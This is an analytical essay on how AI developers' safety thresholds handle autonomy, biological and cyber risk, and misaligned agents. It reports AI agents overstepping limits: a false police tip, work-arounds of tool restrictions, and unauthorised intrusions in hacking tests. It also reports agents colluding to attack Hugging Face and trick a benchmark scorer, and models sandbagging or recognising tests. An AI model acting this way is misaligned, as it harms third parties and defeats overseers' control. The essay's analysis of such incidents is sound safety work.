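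In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI published data on how its agents performed in daily use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs, but agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. The two results are compatible, but we can learn much about autonomy only from the November data, because the September announcement described work done under human direction.

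Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to attack forecasts built on METR's plot. He calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. His figures for the leading models in September imply an internal horizon at OpenAI of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a general capability index, not METR's tests, and some of the tasks that agents failed at work may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap of that size is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can safely hand over.

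### Measuring the human's role

Instead of timing tasks, a drafter can ask what the human does. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role:

1. As an **operator**, the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a **consultant**, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
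4. As an **approver**, the user is called on only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something risky.
5. As an **observer**, the user watches and can switch the agent off.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and its surroundings. It also sketches a test of those abilities, which finds the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a set accuracy. This would come closer to measuring autonomy than a time horizon does, because it varies the amount of help. However, evaluators would have to run the test with people or simulated users, which makes it slower and harder to standardise.

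An auditor can often determine a product's autonomy level from its design and settings, without testing the model. But the auditor can't tell from the settings whether the human performs the assigned role. For example, an approver who accepts hundreds of requests without reading them is effectively an observer.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic studied actual behaviour in sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and in a sample of the actions that agents took through its programming interface. In Claude Code, it measured how long the agent worked before it stopped and how often people interrupted it. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Growth was fairly smooth across new model releases, and Anthropic took this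 as a sign that capability was not the only cause. Users may have been learning to trust the agent or giving it larger jobs.

New users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Supervision would therefore appear to fall sharply with experience if a clause counted approvals, but to rise if it counted interruptions.

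Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions taken through its programming interface had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude produced these estimates by judging each action from its context. Anthropic could not see everything that happened on its customers' side, including whether somebody approved an action before it took effect. Customers would have to supply those records, and a developer that relied only on what it could see itself could easily miss the few unsupervised agents that matter most.

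### When a model recognises the test

Any measure that relies on a test is exposed to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for autonomy tests. The models in the study are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at it.

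A model that recognises a test might hold back, making its measured time horizon too short, so that a crossed threshold goes unnoticed. It might also behave better than usual, which would spoil a test of propensity. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that such underperformance was unlikely, but the review also caught many cases of cheating, which would make the horizon too long if nobody corrected for it. METR also drew confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could mislead, so it depended partly on information from the company it was evaluating.

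Skill benchmarks have the same weakness, and they share the problem of under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what a model can do. Time horizons may suffer more from it, because a poorly designed scaffold or a tight limit on text can make a model fail a long task it could otherwise finish. Short question-and-answer tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they saturate sooner and are easy to game if the questions leak. Time horizons can be gamed more subtly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a developer could have gained a lot by training on a few topics.

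Records of real use avoid some of these difficulties. They do not saturate, since people can always give an agent a longer job, and collecting them takes little work once a company keeps logs. There is no artificial test for the model to detect, although it could still behave differently if it detected monitoring. But the records cannot show a dangerous ability until a user calls on it, and there are none for a new model until somebody deploys it, at least inside the company.

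### What a clause could cite today

The firmest basis for a clause is what an agent is permitted to do: which systems it can reach, which actions it can take without approval and whether anyone can reverse them. An outsider can check these permissions against settings and logs, and they don't depend on how a model performs in a test. A clause can use Feng and colleagues' levels to define the human's role, but it should also require evidence that the approvals are real, such as how often people refuse a request and how long they take to decide. System B would trigger such a clause on the day its owner switched it on.

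Field measures such as the longest unattended run and the rate of interruption are good enough for reporting duties but not yet for an automatic halt, because a change in either can mean that people are supervising less or just differently.

A time horizon can reasonably trigger a closer look at a model's skill on long tasks. The clause would have to specify the version of the task suite, the success rate and which end of the confidence interval counts. For safety, the upper end makes more sense. If the trigger were an upper end of 40 hours, Opus 4.6 would have led to a review but Opus 4.5 would not. If a model is too capable for the suite to measure, the clause should treat the level as reached until someone produces a test that the model can fail. That rule would cause some false alarms, which is tolerable when the consequence is a review, but it would be a poor way to decide who owes money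 under a contract.

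## When is a model's skill enough to make it dangerous?

People who misuse a model can supervise it at every step, so a trigger based on unsupervised work may miss the misuse. Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons therefore mostly measure how much a model helps people. Thresholds for cyberattacks are more mixed, and OpenAI's highest one requires a model that can work alone.

### Chemical and biological weapons

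The current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ mainly in whom the model helps and what they compare its help with.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Developing and using a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
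| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known threats | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model makes a biological threat itself using connected equipment | Not stated |
| Google, uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

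OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, which keeps its threshold from shifting as models improve. If it instead compared each model with whatever people could already use, including last year's chatbots, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous one without any single model meeting the threshold. Google also uses a fixed baseline, but its staff may consider rival models when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

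System A, the expert adviser with no tools, could meet every threshold in the table, though not the second half of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a model to do the work itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and safeguards for a new model, suggests that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning practical laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and the know-how that experts rarely write down. An adviser can help with both. A novice whose procedure keeps failing could describe what happened, and System A could suggest the likely cause and what to try next, as often as necessary.

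### What uplift trials have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and staff taught them safety but no laboratory methods.

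Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it to about a quarter.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

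Test scores had suggested a much larger effect. According to METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In the laboratory, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

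AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had access to AI models with novices who had only the internet, on several sets of biology problems relevant to weapons. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so access to the models did not give them all of the models' skill.

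Experts may be able to use more of a model's skill than novices can, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. When Anthropic tested biologists with PhDs for its Claude Mythos Preview system card, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully viable, and the test involved no lab work. No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in the lab. That gap is important because Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and half of OpenAI's Critical level concern skilled people.

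A high score on a biology test is therefore good evidence of a model's knowledge, but weak evidence that a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. The trial's laboratory results may also be out of date, because the models it used are more than a year old.

None of the policies states how much uplift is enough. The expected harm from a 1.4-fold improvement also depends on how many people try. Suppose 100 novices would attempt an attack over some period, each with a 1% chance of success. Raising that chance by a factor of 1.4 takes the expected number of successes from 1 to 1.4. If the model's help also led three times as many people to try, the expected number would be 4.2. A trial in which researchers assign the tasks can't measure how many more people would attempt an attack, although Hong and colleagues found that people with AI were more likely to start each task.

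### "Cannot rule out" as the working trigger

In practice, developers have applied stronger safeguards when they could no longer show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 for this reason. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. These protections included separate models, called classifiers, that screen conversations for dangerous content, and tighter security for the model's weights.

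Eight days before its milestone clause first took effect, Anthropic changed what the clause would require by narrowing the set of attackers the ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, but theft by or through an employee who can copy the weights is a realistic threat.

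As a precaution, OpenAI also treats GPT-6 Astra as High for biological and chemical risk. It based this decision partly on four tests, for which it set "indicative thresholds" based on how well experts did. Astra refused to answer many questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count each refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
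|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the thresholds if refusals count as correct and only two if they don't. Counting them as correct makes sense because a thief who stole the weights could train the refusals away. But all four tests measure the model's knowledge, and Hong and colleagues' results give little reason to think that a novice would succeed with help from a model that beats experts on such questions. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

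For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts the results of biological experiments. It kept one from earlier models and added three based on unpublished data. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, scoring 0.40 on one where the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI set most of the thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts and said it was difficult to know where to put them.

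Acting on "cannot rule out" makes false alarms more likely, and some legitimate researchers will have harmless questions refused. But a false alarm that leads to extra filtering is much better than a missed danger that leads to an epidemic. The quality of the tests also determines when the clause takes effect, since a developer with poor tests can rule out very little. A less scrupulous developer could instead treat a lack of proof as permission to continue.

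### Where autonomy enters the cyber thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. A hardened target has layers of defence, so a single flaw rarely gives an attacker control.

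The Critical level has two alternative conditions, and both involve autonomy:

- With tools, the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems "without human intervention". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have no fix for it.
- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets.

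These triggers require both skill and autonomy. System A doesn't meet them because it can't carry anything out, and system B, the middling agent with administrator access, doesn't because it lacks the skill. The triggers depend on what a model can do, not what it is allowed to do, so a model with these abilities meets the Critical level even if OpenAI makes a person approve each of its steps. The approvals could still count among the safeguards.

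The autonomy element matters because skilled people are scarce. According to OpenAI, a researcher who uses an AI agent to look for software flaws usually suggests ideas, points the agent to parts of the code they know, and stops it from following dead ends. If the model doesn't need this help, an attacker without those skills can attempt the same operation. The attack can also be faster because the agent can keep working while its supervisor sleeps.

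The largest difference is scale. Five experts who each need two weeks per target can attack about ten targets in four weeks. If a model needs two days per target and no guidance, one person could run 100 copies and attack 100 targets in that time. The number of attacks would then be limited by the cost of computing and the number of suitable targets rather than the number of experts. Human defenders would still have to investigate and repair each system, unless they also used AI.

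*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the essay that supported the research categories, expresses more concern about the cyber thresholds than about any others. Cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's three tracked categories whose High level also calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, so setting its threshold too high would delay those safeguards too.

### The Astra determination

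The Critical level had its first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

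On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed more pauses. The company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that OpenAI could study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber risk. Fortune (2026) linked the two-week halt to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have paused because of the milestone clause's threshold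 alone.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security.

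The most relevant evidence came from tests of what Astra could do without human help. OpenAI's experts gave it a goal, source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

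Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, is less informative. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in its attacks.

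An outside test gives some reason to doubt that Astra meets the threshold as written. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successful attacks included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels". The published expert tests describe two targets in detail, so OpenAI had to generalise from a few strong results. That was defensible, because waiting for proof of success against many critical systems would mean waiting until the danger was present, but another developer could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same wording.

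Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It never stopped all work on Astra. When it could not rule out that the model was Critical, it paused the parts of the work that fell short of its new requirements, and by the time it formally found the model to be Critical, it considered the safeguards ready. The timing may only reflect how long the testing took. But a developer that controls the date of the finding can avoid a full halt by waiting until it considers its safeguards ready.

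OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after its first warning, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It therefore had to define the Critical standard of protection when it already had a model that might need it.

### Google's test of harm and Anthropic's missing row

Google's cyber threshold has no autonomy condition. A model meets it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Skilled hackers might use a model to find flaws faster while choosing every target and launching every attack themselves. The model would meet Google's threshold if this added enough expected harm. It would not meet OpenAI's Critical level if it depended on the hackers' guidance, though it might reach High by removing a bottleneck.

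Google's wording is tied more closely to harm, but it is harder to apply. Someone has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how much more often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Two honest analysts could disagree about the expected harm by a factor of ten. Testers can check OpenAI's condition more directly by giving a model a goal, leaving it alone and seeing whether it breaks in, and an outsider could repeat that test.

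Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Some of the risk would fall under its threshold for automated research, which mentions weapons development among other fields. For now, though, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under that threshold. A model with Astra's hacking skills would not trigger a cyber-specific safeguard under the table, although Anthropic could still discuss the risk in its reports or restrict the model for other reasons.

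### Could autonomous agents remove the hands-on barrier?

The bench trial suggests an objection to using a model's skill as the trigger for biology. If novices fail because they can't do the practical work, better advice may help them only a little, while an agent that operates laboratory equipment could do that work for them. In that case, autonomy would be the more important ability to monitor.

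OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the main bottlenecks it considers for the Critical level and includes autonomous agents among the possible threat actors. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra, found progress on biology tasks that an agent does by itself. When a version of Astra without refusals tried to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, all of that work was on a computer.

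Physical work is harder to automate. OpenAI has tested whether AI can improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA. It chose this method partly because the reaction takes place in one tube at one temperature, with controlled ingredients and a clear measure of success. Many laboratory tasks have none of these advantages. Growing living cells, for instance, takes days of careful handling, and a mistake may not show until much later.

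An agent also needs access to equipment. It could operate a robotic laboratory or order experiments from a company that runs them for customers, but in both cases somebody else can check the work or refuse it. It is sensible for a milestone clause to cover this access. However, the agent's need for equipment does not make system A's advice any safer, because a person with laboratory training can do the physical work that the agent cannot.

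The objection therefore supports adding an autonomy condition to the biological thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level already has one, and a model can meet that level either by helping an expert or by doing the work alone. If the level required both, a model that could guide an expert to a new pathogen would not meet it until it could also run a laboratory.

### What an autonomy-only clause would miss

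A clause based on permission would miss every kind of misuse in which the attacker stays in charge. It would not apply to a novice who follows a model's advice on a known weapon, a well-funded team that uses a model in place of a specialist it can't recruit, or skilled hackers who direct an AI system at each step.

A clause based on the ability to work alone would do better, because developers now sell the same general-purpose models as advisers and as agents. Astra, for example, is strong in both roles. But the ability to advise and the ability to work alone can arrive at different times. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with biology. An autonomy trigger set at a 40-hour time horizon would not have fired even for the later Opus 4.5.

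Autonomy is more useful as a trigger when the number of attacks matters more than their quality. An agent of ordinary skill could do a lot of damage by attacking thousands of poorly defended organisations, even if it found no zero-days. OpenAI's Critical level would not cover that agent because the targets are not hardened, but OpenAI's High level might, since automating the use of known flaws could remove a bottleneck. Google dropped its threshold for such attacks in 2025, and its remaining threshold would cover the agent only if the expected harm were severe.

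## Which clauses cover systems that act without supervision?

The thresholds for weapons and hacking are mostly written with a human attacker in mind, but Anthropic and Google each also have a threshold for harm that a system causes through its own actions. Google's depends on what a model can do, while Anthropic's also depends on where people use it and how much they trust it. There is now some evidence to check these thresholds against, because on several occasions in 2026 AI agents acted outside their instructions on other people's computers.

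### Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems

Anthropic calls this threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system has to meet four conditions:

- People rely on it heavily.
- It has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously.
- It has at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge, such as hiding what it is doing.

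Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This applies whether someone deliberately directed the system towards sabotage or it acquired the goal by accident. This definition is broader than the one in Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, which excluded threats where humans' harmful intentions are central.

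Moderate abilities are enough because these systems already have access and people rely on them. An agent that already edits the code for training new models can tamper with that code without breaking into anything. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively internally. Such systems could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The threshold might later apply to systems inside governments.

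The three invented systems show how the conditions combine. Suppose system B works at an ordinary company, and system C works at an AI developer, on the developer's own models.

| Condition | A: expert adviser, no tools | B: middling agent, wide access | C: expert fleet, humans approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy reliance | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Access to sensitive assets | No | Yes | Yes |
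| Moderate autonomy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moderate subterfuge | Unclear | Doubtful | Probably |
| Plausible route to global catastrophe | No | No | Yes |

System B falls outside this threshold because control of one company's email and payments is not a plausible route to a global catastrophe. The same agent might meet the threshold if an AI developer or a defence ministry owned it. System C meets the threshold even though people approve its work, because approvals count only as a safeguard, as they do under OpenAI's Critical level for hacking.

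None of the conditions concerns propensity, so a system can meet the threshold without ever having shown any tendency towards sabotage. Its tendencies matter only when the developer argues that it is safe. At first, the developer can base that argument mainly on what the system cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic recommends some combination of code review, internal monitoring, limits on what each system can reach, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

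Those recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to use its risk reports to describe its systems' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the industry standard, but says it cannot guarantee this because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Crossing the threshold therefore leads to disclosure but does not halt anything by itself.

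### Capability thresholds and usage thresholds

Anthropic's table lists this threshold under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", although the text introducing the table mentions only capability thresholds. A capability is a property of the model, so every copy has it, including a stolen one, and the developer can test for it before release. A usage threshold depends on what people do with a particular copy, so the same model can be above it at one organisation and below it at another. A copy can also cross the threshold when an administrator gives it access to a new system, and drop back below it when the administrator removes that access.

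Neither change would show up in benchmark scores. To tell whether a system has crossed a usage threshold, someone has to check which accounts and permissions it has and which of its decisions people no longer review.

Anthropic's threshold requires both kinds of condition, so it avoids some false alarms by excluding highly capable models unconnected to other systems and simple scripts with administrator access.

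### Google's tracked level

Google bases its threshold on the model alone. The threshold combines situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in, with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

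System A, the adviser with no tools, could reach this level if it reasoned well enough about its own situation. That false alarm would do little harm, because it would lead to a periodic assessment of the remaining risk, which can take into account the model's tendencies and Google's defences. Missing System B is more serious. A middling model would probably fall below the level, and Google deems any model below all its levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, regardless of how much access users give it.

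Google's rules for internal use depend on the type of risk. For weapons and hacking, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. For stealth and AI research, it must also find the remaining risk acceptable before any "high-risk internal deployment", but not before developing the model further. If internal use looks too risky, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

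Anthropic puts more emphasis on internal use because it expects the danger to appear there first. Google promises a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment. It also tests earlier versions "as appropriate", but a model that it never intends to release has no deadline for the full assessment. OpenAI had trouble with such a model in July 2026.

### A false tip from a small model

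On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about such cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of those pages was on the police site, and the model filled in the form as if it might know something about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

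Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 places it in the company's "small, fast model class", and the model was nine months old by then. The task required live web access and the ability to submit a form, but no unusual skill. No threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers this situation, because the model wasn't helping with weapons or automating research, and submitting a form on a public website does not amount to extensive access to sensitive assets.

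The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude models running commands on someone else's server, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassing limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

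Most of these behaviours were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The report does not establish how common this propensity is. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or a rate.

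Existing propensity tests would have given little warning. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its test of "agentic misalignment", which checks for behaviour such as blackmail. Blackmail is very different from a made-up police tip, so a model could pass that test and still send one. Anthropic also said in the Haiku 4.5 system card, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), that the model had often shown that it recognised the scenarios as tests, and that the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

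Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The restriction applied to every model, regardless of skill. Anthropic also began changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

### More capable models in hacking tests

Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

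One model involved was Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, which was too capable for METR to measure with its tasks. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions, which weakens the excuse that the models believed they were in a simulation.

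In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately turned on internet access for a hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

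Anthropic's own first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many of the 141,000 runs may have offered no chance to attack a real system, and Anthropic was looking for a more specific kind of misconduct. But the gap illustrates how hard it would be for a clause to express a propensity as a single number, since the rate depends on the task, the access and what counts as overstepping. Rare cases are also easy to miss. Anthropic's first search overlooked the fourth incident, and a later search had to cover some 481 million transcripts.

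Again, no threshold applied. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, and nobody relies heavily on a model that is only taking a test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the most serious case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. The researchers published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own 37-page analysis (Fortune, 2026).

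*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and intended each to work in isolation. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another through an unauthorised shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

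The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected it to help the other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly took part.

The agents were skilled enough to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The models behind them included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model behind the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical for cybersecurity. The agents' success suggests that at least one of the models had reached the High level, which calls for safeguards against misalignment. However, OpenAI no longer had a threshold for long-range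 autonomy.

The main problem was that the isolation did not work, and a higher score on a hacking test would not have revealed this. The agents also did things together that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one gave hundreds of assignments to others. Testing the agents one at a time would have underestimated what the system OpenAI deployed could do.

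The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine earlier incidents during training. They also gave the company the right to redact non-public information, though they reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. One of them, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" and possibly the last one. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

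### Can permission and propensity matter more than skill?

The expected harm from unsupervised actions is roughly the number of tasks, times the chance that a system oversteps on each one, times the average harm when it does. Propensity determines how often the system oversteps. Skill mainly affects the average harm, and permission affects it too, because a system with more access can do more damage.

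Suppose a cheap, moderately capable agent does a million tasks a month and oversteps on one in 10,000, causing 100 incidents a month. A much stronger agent does 10,000 tasks a month and oversteps on one in 100,000, causing one incident every ten months. For the stronger agent to be as dangerous overall, its average incident would have to do 1,000 times as much harm. That is possible if its incident is a break-in at a hospital and the weaker agent only sends nonsensical forms. It is much less likely if the weaker agent can make payments and delete records.

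System B's skill does not change when its owner gives it administrator access, so an evaluation before release can't detect the increase in risk. This is the main argument against a threshold based on the model alone. Similarly, Anthropic said its earlier simulations of agents that blackmailed people suggested caution about giving current models roles with little human oversight and access to sensitive information.

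The usual reply is that severe harm still requires skill, and the 2026 incidents largely support this. A small model's tip ended up as spam, while the break-in at Hugging Face required models that were very good at hacking. Google accepts models below its levels for the same reason, since such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute much to a severe outcome.

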